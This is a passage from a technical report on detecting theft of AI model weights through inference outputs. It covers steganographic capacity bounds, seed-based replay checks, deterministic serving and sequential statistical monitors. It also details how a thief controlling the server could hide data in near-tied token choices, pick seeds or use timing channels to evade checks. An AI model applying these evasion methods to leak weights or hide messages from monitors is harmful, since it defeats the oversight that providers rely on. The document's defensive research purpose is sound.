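Once the warden knows the seed, the thief can hide data only by using the randomness that rounding adds. Suppose rounding can shift the boundary between the two words anywhere from 0.899 to 0.901. A draw in that range could legitimately produce either word, but only one draw in 500 falls there.

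Rinberg and colleagues model weight theft as a game between a thief and a warden. The thief controls both the inference server and a client, which may agree on codes and secret keys beforehand. The server receives a string of n bits that stands for the weights and is random so that compression cannot shorten it. In each round, the client sends a prompt and the server returns either the model's original answer or an altered one. The warden may inspect the prompt, the answer and the seed, and can replay them on a trusted copy of the model.

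The thief wins if the client recovers all n bits correctly and the warden has not caught an altered answer. The warden also loses if he exceeds a fixed number of inspections or alarms, so he cannot win by flagging everything. If he inspects 10,000 of a million answers, a thief who alters only one escapes 99% of the time, whatever checking method the warden uses. In practice, a single answer is too short to hold a model's weights, so the thief has to alter a great many.

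The paper is inconsistent about who picks the seed. In the game, the client submits it with each prompt, but Rinberg and colleagues also list, as a condition for the system's security, that no attacker may choose or influence it. Deployments should follow the stricter rule, particularly for the server. A server that could choose seeds could try one after another until an honest answer contained the bits it wanted, and a replay would match perfectly. The seeds therefore have to come from a machine that the thief does not control.

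### A limit when the client knows the seed

The revised version of the paper contains three theorems about a single answer of ℓ tokens. Theorem 5.1 covers the most dangerous thief, whose client knows both the seed and the model's probabilities.

The warden calculates the probability that an honest server would produce this exact answer, given the prompt, the seed and ordinary rounding differences. He accepts an answer of ℓ tokens only if that probability is at least 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is a threshold the provider chooses. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) different answers can pass. Each can stand for one message, so the thief can send at most τ bits per token. If τ is 0.1, a 500-token answer carries at most 50 bits, and the thief's chance of getting a 100-bit secret through in that answer is at most one in 2⁵⁰.

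Rinberg and colleagues think a skilled thief could come close to this limit. In their experiments, they apply the same counting to each token, so a position where the checker would accept k different tokens carries at most log₂ k bits.

The theorem also includes a limit on false alarms, but it is useless in practice. Every answer that the warden rejects has an honest probability below 2^(−ℓτ), and a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^ℓ answers. Multiplying the two gives

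false-alarm rate ≤ 2^(ℓ(log₂ V − τ))

For a vocabulary of 200,000, log₂ V is about 17.6. With τ at 0.1 and 500 tokens, the limit on the probability is 2 to the power of about 8,750, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. The limit drops below 1 only if τ is above 17.6, which lets the thief use the entire vocabulary.

Markov's inequality does slightly better. If rounding leaves an average of 0.01 bits of entropy per token, at most a tenth of honest answers can exceed a threshold of 0.1 bits per token. A service with millions of customers could not tolerate false alarms on a tenth of its honest answers, so the provider has to measure the real rate on honest traffic.

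### Limits when the client lacks the seed

A thief can hide less data if his client never learns the seed, because the client cannot tell which tokens the server was free to choose. Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 cover this case with a simplified model of rounding. At each position, the warden permits q tokens with probability p and a single token otherwise, independently of other positions. Based on their experiments, Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, so the server can choose between two tokens at an average of one position in 50.

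Both theorems require a seed with more bits than the answer can carry, because otherwise the server could write the whole seed into the answer. For a 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 200,000, the seed must be longer than about 8,800 bits.

Theorem 5.3 also requires the random draw for each token to depend on the tokens before it. The server then cannot look up all the free positions in advance and has to try out different openings to find an answer with more of them. The theorem limits the number of tries, which a provider could enforce by insisting that the server produce tokens at a minimum speed. Under these conditions, the limit is

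(p + δ) log₂ q bits per token

where δ is a safety margin. The chance that a thief beats the margin shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With the suggested values, the limit is 0.02 bits per token plus the margin.

The margin matters for short answers. A 500-token answer has ten free positions on average, but about one in 300 has 20 or more, so a server with time to test several hundred variants of an answer might double the rate at which it hides data.

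Theorem 5.2 allows the thief no tries at all. A trusted machine releases the randomness for each token only after the server has committed to the one before. Rinberg and colleagues give this limit:

log₂ q − h(1−p) − (1−p) log₂(q−1)

Here h(x) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities x and 1−x. With p = 0.02 and q = 2, the last term is zero and h(0.98) is 0.14, so the formula gives 0.86 bits per token. That is 43 times the limit in Theorem 5.3, although the thief has less freedom. Other values of p give stranger results. The formula gives a full bit per token if the server never has a choice (p = 0) and zero bits if it has a choice at half the positions (p = 0.5).

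The proof seems to misuse a standard formula for noisy channels. At 98% of positions, the client sees a token that the server did not choose, and the proof treats those tokens as random noise. The formula's input is the probability that a symbol arrives wrong, and the proof uses 98%. At that error rate, the client could easily read the message by reversing every symbol. A random pick between two tokens is right half the time, so the real error rate is 49%. The formula then gives 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token.

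That lower figure assumes the two candidates are equally likely in ordinary text. If their natural odds were nine to one, the same calculation would give about 0.00075, because a rare word stands out more. The limit in Theorem 5.3 does not depend on this assumption and should also cover the thief in Theorem 5.2, who makes only one try. For safe planning, a provider should therefore use 0.02, not 0.86.

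The table shows how long it would take to steal a one-terabyte model at each rate if the service sends out a terabyte of text a day, at 4.5 bytes per token, and colluding clients receive every answer. The last column gives the number of tokens needed to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

| Limit | Bits per token | Time to steal one terabyte | Tokens to leak a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warden has no seed, text averages one bit per token | 1 | 36 days | 256 |
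| Theorem 5.1 with τ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 year | 2,560 |
| Theorem 5.3, without the margin | 0.02 | 5 years | 12,800 |
| Theorem 5.2 as printed | 0.86 | 42 days | 300 |
| Theorem 5.2 with the error rate corrected | 0.0003 | 340 years | 890,000 |

At the limit in Theorem 5.3, a single account could collect a key in a few long answers.

### Where the proofs stop

The suggested value of p may be too low for a busy service. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers branched at about 5% of the points in the resulting tree of texts. With Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, only 0.2% of points branched. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replayed honest answers from four models, and between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens differed. Near-ties must be more common than these mismatches, because a near-tie can produce the same token both times. If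 each near-tie were equally likely to go either way, a 1.75% mismatch rate would imply near-ties at 3.5% of positions. Doubling p doubles the limit in Theorem 5.3 and roughly quadruples the corrected figure for Theorem 5.2.

The thief also writes the prompts. He could ask for text in which many next tokens are almost equally likely, so that each random draw is more likely to fall near a boundary between tokens. He could also ask for text in which near-ties come in clusters, which breaks the assumption of independence. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and leave them to future work. In an informal test, they gave Llama 3.3 70B a list of 99 random numbers and asked for another. Ten runs with the random choices fixed produced only two different numbers. This is encouraging, but a determined thief would search for prompts that cause much more variation. Unusual prompts also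 make the measured false-alarm rate unreliable, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say it holds only for the mix of prompts used to measure it.

Common ways of speeding up a model can also give the thief more tokens to choose from. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, so the warden has to permit more tokens at each position.

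Keeping the seed from the client may be difficult when the thief runs the server. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that a seed stays secret after a full compromise, and they tested a server that knew the seed. Their codes carried between 0.007 and 0.047 bits per token. The fastest exceeded the 0.02 in Theorem 5.3, but some of the faster ones set off their detector.

All three theorems leave out covert channels, which matters more as the limit on tokens tightens. If the server could signal one bit per 500-token answer by replying quickly or slowly, it would leak an extra 0.002 bits per token, seven times the corrected figure for Theorem 5.2.

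Besides accurate logs and an honest checker, the proofs require that the thief cannot predict which answers the provider will replay. A thief who could predict this could hide stolen data in the other answers without being limited to plausible tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having separate teams run several checkers on isolated machines, using a copy of the code from before the break-in. Each checker could be restricted to sending out only its verdicts, so that the thief could not use it to extract the weights. A thief who took over all the checkers could still make them approve every altered answer.

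## Experiments that replay answers to check them

Experiments since 2025 have tested how well replay checks work on real models with real rounding errors. The seed matters because simpler defences, which inspect only the outgoing text, are weak.

### Filters that read only the text

The most basic filter searches answers for suspicious patterns, such as long runs of digits. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief can evade it by re-encoding the data, for example by turning the numbers into words.

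A better filter measures how natural the text is. Karvonen's 2024 paper *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposed running a small language model over everything the inference servers send out. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives each token a one-in-20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Weights written out as text would be gibberish and score far higher than an ordinary answer.

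The small model costs little to run, and it can check answers after they are sent, so customers do not have to wait. Karvonen also argued that a provider could tolerate many false alarms. If it let through 100 megabytes of flagged text a day, a thief using only that allowance would need 20,000 days to steal a two-terabyte model.

He expected that disguising terabytes of weights as natural language would be extremely hard. But a thief who controls the inference server can hide data without changing how often each word appears, so the text reads fluently and its perplexity stays normal. A perplexity filter stops the thief from sending arbitrary tokens, which could carry about 16 bits each, but not from hiding data in the natural randomness of text.

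### How a replay check works

Rinberg and colleagues start with a log in which the gateway records, for every request, the prompt, the answer, the seed, and the versions of the model and code the server was supposed to run. Nobody must be able to alter the log later, which the provider can enforce by storing cryptographic fingerprints of the entries on several independent systems.

A separate process then picks some of the logged answers at random and keeps the choice secret. An isolated machine with a trusted copy of the model replays the chosen answers.

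To check a logged answer, the checker feeds the whole prompt and answer into the model in a single pass. The model computes the probabilities for the next token at every position, given the prompt and the preceding tokens the server actually sent, so a mismatch at one position does not affect the rest. Generating the answer again would fail at the first harmless difference. If the server wrote "the cat sat on" and the checker wrote "the cat sat beside", the two texts would continue differently and every later comparison would be meaningless.

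The single pass also takes less computing time, because a model processes existing text 3 to 10 times as fast as it generates new text, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

For each position, the checker then uses the seed to repeat the random draw and compares the resulting token with the one in the log.

### Two ways to draw a token

The checker repeats the draw differently depending on the serving software. Suppose the model is continuing "The weather today is" and gives "nice" a probability of 0.6, "fine" 0.3 and "mild" 0.1.

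Hugging Face's software and Ollama use the inverse probability transform, the method from the earlier weather example. On the line from 0 to 1, "nice" now covers 0 to 0.6, "fine" covers 0.6 to 0.9, and "mild" covers the rest. If the seed gives the number 0.601, the server writes "fine". If rounding on the checker raises the probability of "nice" to 0.602, the same number gives "nice", so an honest answer produces a mismatch.

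To allow for this, the checker can replace the number with a bell curve centred on 0.601 and measure how much of the curve falls on each word's stretch of the line. With a width of 0.01, about 46% falls on "nice", 54% on "fine" and almost none on "mild", so the checker would accept either of the first two and flag the third.

The widely used serving program vLLM uses the other method, the Gumbel-max trick. It uses the seed to generate a random number for each word, adds that number to the logarithm of the word's probability, and picks the word with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so the program picks each word with exactly its assigned probability.

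| Word | Probability | Logarithm | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.20 | −0.31 |
| fine | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| mild | 0.1 | −2.30 | 1.10 | −1.20 |

Here "fine" wins. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) scores each token by how far its total falls short of the winner's. "Fine" scores 0, "nice" scores 0.06 and "mild" scores 0.95. A small rounding error could easily have put "nice" ahead of "fine", but it would not explain a gap of 0.95. Services usually exclude very unlikely tokens before the draw, and the checker gives the maximum score to any excluded token that the server sent.

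### Why honest replays differ

Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each step rounds back down to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A GPU adds up thousands of numbers to produce each score, and the order depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests it is handling together. The batch size changes with how many other customers are using the service. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason the same prompt produces different answers, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). In one of the lab's tests, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different answers, even though the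 software always picked the most likely token.

The type of chip, the number of chips sharing the work and the software version also change the rounding. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny numerical change can send a token to a different expert. Experts also have limited capacity, so the choice of expert can depend on other customers' requests in the same batch.

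Karvonen and colleagues measured how often tokens from an honest server matched on replay. For two models with 8 billion parameters, about 99% matched in every honest setup. Results varied more for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. About 99.9% of its tokens matched when the server and the checker used the same type of chip and the same software, 98% when the server split the model across four chips, 97% when it used an older type of chip, and 95% when it ran Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. The paper's summary gives the match rate as over 98%, which is too high for the last two cases.

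A checker built from different chips and software is less likely to be compromised in the same break-in as the server, but these figures show that it produces more false mismatches, which make a real theft harder to detect.

Even when the mismatch rate is low, a long answer often contains at least one mismatch. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replayed honest answers from four models, between 41% and 87% of answers had at least one. A provider that raised an alarm at every mismatch would therefore often flag honest servers.

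### Serving software that removes the noise

Thinking Machines Lab also published a fix, which rewrites the GPU routines (kernels) to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical answers in 1,000 runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that the fix reduces throughput (tokens produced per second) by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, another serving program, later cut the loss to about 34%.

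Both vLLM and SGLang now offer a mode that makes outputs exactly reproducible, but it can greatly reduce throughput on busy servers. In tests in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed exact reproducibility forced its whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74% and proposes reducing them by padding every batch to a fixed shape, because most ordinary kernels already give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch's shape stays the same.

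None of this guarantees that a replay will match, because a replay check changes more than the batch size. The server generates the answer token by token, while the checker processes it in one pass. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this difference by comparing the models' raw scores bit for bit. In vLLM's reproducible mode, all 384 comparisons matched on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 3 4B, only 5 of 384 matched with one version of a key kernel and 192 with another. In SGLang's reproducible mode, 3 of 384 matched on each model with one of its two kernels.

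Most differences in raw scores are too small to change the chosen token, so the token mismatch rate would be far lower than these results suggest. The results do show that two popular "deterministic" modes are not yet deterministic for this purpose. Qin and colleagues built a serving program, Vosti, and mathematically proved that its scheduling and the kernels they selected keep the results the same. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's reproducible modes but more slowly than vLLM's normal mode. All the tests ran on one type of chip, so replaying answers on different hardware would still produce noise.

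Rinberg and colleagues suggest a less demanding partial fix. When several tokens are nearly tied, the server could choose one by a fixed rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical order, and the checker would apply the same rule. This would remove most of the thief's freedom to choose tokens, since he has that freedom only where tokens are nearly tied.

### Detecting faults and wrong seeds

Karvonen and colleagues designed their score mainly to check whether companies that sell access to open models run them as advertised. They took 2,000 prompts from a public collection of chats and generated answers of up to 512 tokens with each of three models. Some set-ups were correct but ran on different hardware. Others had deliberate faults, such as weights compressed to 4 bits each, a compressed cache (the model's working memory), a slightly wrong temperature (which controls how random the word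 choices are), or the wrong seed.

They then averaged the scores over groups of tokens and tested how well the average separated faulty groups from honest ones. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models. Each figure is the chance that a faulty group scores worse than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | Weights at 4 bits | Cache at 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
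|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The wrong-seed column matters most for weight theft, because the best hiding methods replace the random draw with encrypted data, which looks like a wrong seed to a checker. With the wrong seed, 85% of the tokens still matched, because the next token is often nearly certain whatever the draw. The other 15% were enough to detect the wrong seed almost every time within 100 tokens.

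Text filters cannot detect this fault. On the same model, the average surprise per token, the quantity behind perplexity, was 0.27 with both the right seed and the wrong one. Karvonen and colleagues also compressed a model and lowered its temperature until its average surprise matched the original's. A detector based on surprise then did little better than chance, but their own score still detected the compressed model.

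A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, because he can limit his changes to places where two tokens are nearly tied. These tests did not include such a thief.

### How much a thief could still hide

Rinberg and colleagues used the number of tokens the checker would accept at each position to calculate the most data a thief could send, without guessing the thief's strategy.

The experiments used 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and generated up to 500 tokens for each. They tested two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and two Qwen mixture-of-experts models, the larger of which was Qwen3-30B-A3B. All four models ran on vLLM with a fixed seed.

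With the gap score alone, about 0.1% of honest tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B received the worst possible score, as did a huge number of implausible tokens. A checker lenient enough to pass these honest tokens would also pass almost the whole vocabulary.

They fixed this with a second test, based on the token's rank in the model's raw scores, before the random numbers come in. Most honest tokens ranked in the top 16 or so. Combining the two tests gives three classes:

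| Class | Gap score | Rank | Most a thief can send with the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Acceptable | Any | One bit if two tokens are acceptable, two bits if four are, and so on |
| Suspicious | Too large | Within the cutoff | 3 bits with a cutoff of 8 |
| Dangerous | Too large | Beyond the cutoff | About 16 bits |

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a rank cutoff of 8 and settings that labelled fewer than 0.5% of honest tokens suspicious, the thief could use less than 0.5% of the channel. Rinberg and colleagues base their estimate that replay checks slow a theft by a factor of at least 200 on this result. Longer prompts, of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, weakened the result only slightly.

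The percentage is relative to what a thief could send by choosing freely from the whole vocabulary, which is about 16 bits per token. Half a percent of that is 0.08 bits per token. But text produced this way would be gibberish, and even a perplexity filter would stop it. A fairer baseline is a thief who writes fluent text and faces no replay check.

The average surprise of 0.27 on this model gives a rough idea of how much that thief could hide, about 0.4 bits per token if Karvonen and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual. The table compares the three cases for a one-terabyte model and a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, at 4.5 bytes per token, assuming colluding clients collect every answer.

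| What limits the thief | Bits per token | Time to steal one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2 days |
| Text must look natural | 0.4 | 3 months |
| Replay check with known seed | 0.08 | 15 months |

By this estimate, replay checks slow a careful thief by a factor of about five rather than 200. The actual slowdown could be larger, because 0.08 is a ceiling that no known attack has reached and because a thief could ask for more random text, which would raise the 0.4. It would be smaller if unusual prompts also raised the 0.08.

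The paper gives its false-alarm rate as 10⁻² in the abstract but as 10⁻²%, which is 100 times lower, in the list of contributions. The charts' axes are in percent, so the second figure is correct. The checker therefore labels about one in 10,000 honest tokens as dangerous. The test had about 250,000 tokens, so this estimate is based on only about 25 false alarms.

The false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 is per token, so if false alarms fell at random, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest policy, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. Over runs of 250 honest answers, it raised a false alarm in every run on three models and in 98% of runs on the fourth.

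The same policy completely missed an attack in which the thief did not know the seed and hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token by choosing among the model's top few candidates. These choices produced many suspicious tokens but no dangerous ones. Rinberg and colleagues had left providers to decide how to combine the labels of many tokens, so the failure is in one simple rule, not in the labels. However, the published bound depends on someone counting the suspicious tokens, which requires statistics that stay reliable over months of monitoring.

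### How many answers to replay

A provider can catch a theft of the whole model by replaying only a few answers. Suppose a thief ignores the checker and fills some answers entirely with stolen data, at 16 bits per token. By the table above, he needs about two full days' worth of traffic to send out the whole model. If he spreads the theft over 200 days, about 1% of all answers will contain stolen data instead of real output.

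Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of answers are altered, replaying 460 random answers gives a 99% chance of picking at least one altered answer, and replaying 12,460 gives a 99% chance of picking at least 100. These numbers hardly depend on total traffic, just as a poll of a large country needs no more people than a poll of a small one. If the average answer is two kilobytes, a terabyte a day is 500 million answers, so replaying 12,460 means checking about one in 40,000.

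Replaying a small sample of answers does little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 16 freely chosen tokens, so a thief needs to alter only one answer, and a provider that replays one answer in 40,000 would almost certainly miss it. To catch it, the provider would have to check every answer before sending it. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option, with the server regenerating any answer that fails. Customers would then have to wait for whole answers, and the checker would have to process every prompt again. Prompts make up most of the traffic from AI agents, so checking could take much more computation than the answers' length suggests.

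Replays could also be used to find faults in the service, which may help justify their expense. Karvonen and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic disclosed a fault that had gone unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. A replay check is meant to detect this kind of departure from what the model should have written.

### What the experiments leave open

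Neither team tested speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large model to accept or replace. Many services use it because it can double their speed. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a check in which the server records, for each token, whether the large model accepted the draft, replaced it, or added a token. This should work for honest companies, but in a weight theft the thief controls the server that writes those records, and could also send data through any false records the check doesn't catch.

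Neither team tested a model near the size of the best commercial ones, which have to run across many chips. Size may not be the main problem, though. In the tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters had three times the mismatch rate of a conventional one with 32 billion. Both of their mixture-of-experts models were noisier than the two conventional ones, but four models are too few to show that the design caused the difference.

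Many false alarms may come from mundane differences in software. Ollama, for example, skips the random draw when only one token is left to choose from, so a checker that draws anyway gets the wrong random numbers from then on. When Karvonen and colleagues examined five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, two of those with high scores were using an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference.

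### Other ways to check an answer

Several other methods test whether a service ran the right model. Most cannot detect hidden messages, because they check the model's calculations but not how the server chose the words.

Activation fingerprints take the least computation of the replay methods. TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer for each token it checks. A checker runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. Karvonen and colleagues' version needs only two tokens to detect weights compressed to 4 bits. But a thief can write any text, run it through the real model and submit genuine fingerprints, which would match because they show only that the model processed the text, not that the model generated it. Fingerprints typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token, more than the text itself, so a provider that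 limits outbound data would want to avoid sending them out.

Statistical tests check the service without access to its internals. One compares a large set of its answers with answers from a trusted copy. Another ranks each answer's probability against those of 100 newly generated answers to the same prompt. Both can detect that the service is running a different model, although the second could not reliably detect weights compressed to 8 bits. Neither can find a message hidden by replacing the random draw that picks each word, no matter how many answers are tested, because every word stays as likely as before.

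A cryptographic proof lets someone without the weights verify that the server did the calculation correctly. Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues extrapolate that one early system, zkLLM, would have needed weeks to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cut the time to milliseconds by revealing only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. However, its proofs contain pieces of the weights, so a provider that wants to keep its weights secret cannot share the proofs.

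By November 2026, full proofs had become practical for occasional use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable also proves that the server drew each token correctly from a seed it did not choose, which would leave a thief no freedom to choose the words. To make exact proofs possible, it runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On one test, that version's top choice of token matched the original's at 86% of positions.

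Sable has two drawbacks for a provider with secret weights. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them. The proof for 4,096 tokens is also 135 mebibytes, more than 7,000 times the size of the text it verifies, so it would have to stay inside the data centre. Anthropic's FlashProve, published at about the same time, hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters, but Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check random sampling. By default, each of its proofs covers a single token, and an optional mode checks every token of an answer against a looser standard.

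| Method | Does the checker need the weights? | Detects a swapped model | Detects a message hidden in fluent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | No | Rarely | No |
| Replay with the seed | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in near-ties |
| Activation fingerprints | Yes | Yes, within a few tokens | No |
| Statistical tests | Yes, for a trusted copy | If the difference is large | No |
| FlashProve | No | Yes | Only in part |
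| Sable | No | Yes | Yes |

Proofs are most useful to customers and auditors, who do not have the weights. A provider has the weights, so it can replay an answer with a fraction of the compute needed to generate it, as long as it can keep one machine out of the thief's control.

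## Experiments that add up evidence across many answers

A replay check produces a result for every token, but the provider still has to decide when those results justify shutting down a server. Reacting to each result separately does not work. At the false-alarm rate that Rinberg and colleagues measured, a provider that replayed 12,460 answers a day would have to investigate more than 600 honest ones. A stricter rule would reduce that number, but a patient thief hides so little data in each answer that no single answer looks wrong.

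The alternative is to add up weak evidence from many answers. People who look for hidden messages in images have long had the same problem. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes senders who spread a message over part of a large set of images, putting more into the images that can safely hold more. Combining the weak evidence from each image is called pooled steganalysis.

No single rule for combining the evidence suits every place the thief might put the data. Rinberg and colleagues point out that he could use all the answers to one customer, the first token of many customers' answers, or all the output of one GPU.

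### The trouble with checking repeatedly

Ordinary statistical tests are designed for one look at the data, so a 5% false-alarm rate applies only if the test is run once. Someone who reruns the test after every new observation and stops at the first positive result will very likely get one eventually, even if there is nothing to find.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) write in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that an important reason scientific results fail to replicate is that researchers check whether their results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. They cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this. A security monitor also has to work this way, because it checks after every answer for as long as the service runs.

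Their solution treats evidence as a gambler's winnings. He starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that everything is normal, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. He can never bet more than he has. If the claim is true, no strategy reliably makes money, so a large fortune is evidence that the claim is false. This holds no matter when he counts his money.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, determines how large the fortune must be. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars, however long he plays. To see why, suppose he stops if he reaches 200 dollars. Because the game is fair, he ends with at most one dollar on average. If his chance of reaching 200 dollars were greater than 1 in 200, those wins alone would push the average above one dollar.

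### What the monitor counts

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied this idea to replay checks. They first needed something to count that is rare in honest answers. Their replays of 250 honest answers from each of four models showed that mismatches alone are too common.

| Model | Tokens that differ on replay | Answers with at least one mismatch | Mismatches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.8 |
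| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 4.6 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 5.5 |

They therefore also recorded the winning candidate's lead over the runner-up for each token. In the earlier weather example, "fine" beat "nice" by 0.06 in the replay, and rounding could easily reverse that. If the lead had been 2, rounding would be unlikely to explain a different word. Across the four models, 10% to 40% of honest tokens mismatched when the lead was smallest, but fewer than 0.1% did when it was largest.

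The monitor tracks seven events per answer. The first is any mismatch, and the other six are mismatches where the winner led by at least a given threshold. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 honest answers from each model to set these thresholds at roughly 0.04, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2.2. An answer counts at most once per event, however many mismatches it contains.

They then used another 125 honest answers per model to measure how often each event normally happens. A small sample can make an event look rarer than it is, so they used a cautious upper bound on each rate. If 10 of the 125 answers trigger an event, the measured rate is 8% but the bound is about 19%. An event that never occurs in the sample still gets a bound of 5.6%. The probability that all seven bounds are at or above the true rates is at least 99.5%.

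### Turning events into bets

The monitor keeps a separate evidence score for each event, starting at 1. After every replayed answer, it updates the score:

new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

A is 1 if the answer triggered the event and 0 if it did not, q is the upper bound on the honest rate, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets λ before it sees the answer, based on the share r of earlier answers that triggered the event:

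λ = (r − q) ÷ (q(1 − q))

To keep r from swinging at the start, the monitor adds half an event and half a non-event to the count. The monitor bets nothing unless r is above q. The bet is at most 0.5 ÷ q, so one answer can cut the score by at most half. If honest answers trigger the event no more often than q, the score does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality applies.

Suppose q is 20% and a thief has taken over the server, so most answers now trigger the event.

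| Answer | Event? | Score multiplied by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | No | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | Yes | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 | 9.4 |
| 5 | No | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 6 | Yes | 2.9 | 13.7 |
| 7 | Yes | 3 | 41 |
| 8 | Yes | 3 | 123 |
| 9 | Yes | 3 | 369 |

The score passes 200 at the ninth answer. On an honest server where the first few answers do not trigger the event, the score falls to 0.63 and then to 0.59, where it stays because r has dropped below 20% and the monitor has stopped betting.

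The monitor raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200, so a single event can trigger it by scoring 1,400. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an honest server ever triggers the alarm is at most 0.5%. Adding the 0.5% chance that one of the bounds is too low limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over the monitor's whole life.

### Who gets caught

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used real chat prompts of up to 512 tokens and limited answers to the same length. For each model, they generated honest answers and altered answers to the same 250 test prompts. From each set, they drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers, allowing repeats, and recorded when the monitor raised an alarm.

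No honest sequence set off the alarm. With the honest answers in their original order, the average score never rose above about 1.2. But all 1,000 sequences for a model reuse the same 250 answers, so they are weak evidence of how rare false alarms would be over months of service. Support for the 1% limit comes from the proof instead.

The monitor caught every thief who did not know the seed. These thieves hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the median alarm came after 6 answers on Llama-3.2-3B, 9 on Qwen3-32B, 10 on OLMoE-1B-7B and 14 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A thief without the seed cannot tell which token the replay will produce, so he changes some tokens where rounding is unlikely to explain the difference. A provider that replayed one in 40,000 of a service's 500 million daily answers would replay 14 answers in about a minute and a half.

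Thieves who knew the seed did much better because they changed tokens only where the top two candidates were nearly tied. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested three versions of this attack, each of which accepted wider gaps between the top two and so hid more data. The table gives the hidden rate in bits per token and the share of sequences in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 answers.

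| Model | Smallest gaps | Medium gaps | Widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.018 bits, 46% | 0.036 bits, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits, 6% | 0.026 bits, 100% | 0.047 bits, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bits, 0% | 0.024 bits, 0% | 0.046 bits, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.017 bits, 0% | 0.030 bits, 0% |

The two models at the bottom have the most mismatches in honest answers. Some of those mismatches occur where the winner has a wide lead, which raises the bounds and makes theft harder to detect. Serving software that reduces rounding differences would therefore reduce false mismatches and make the monitor more sensitive.

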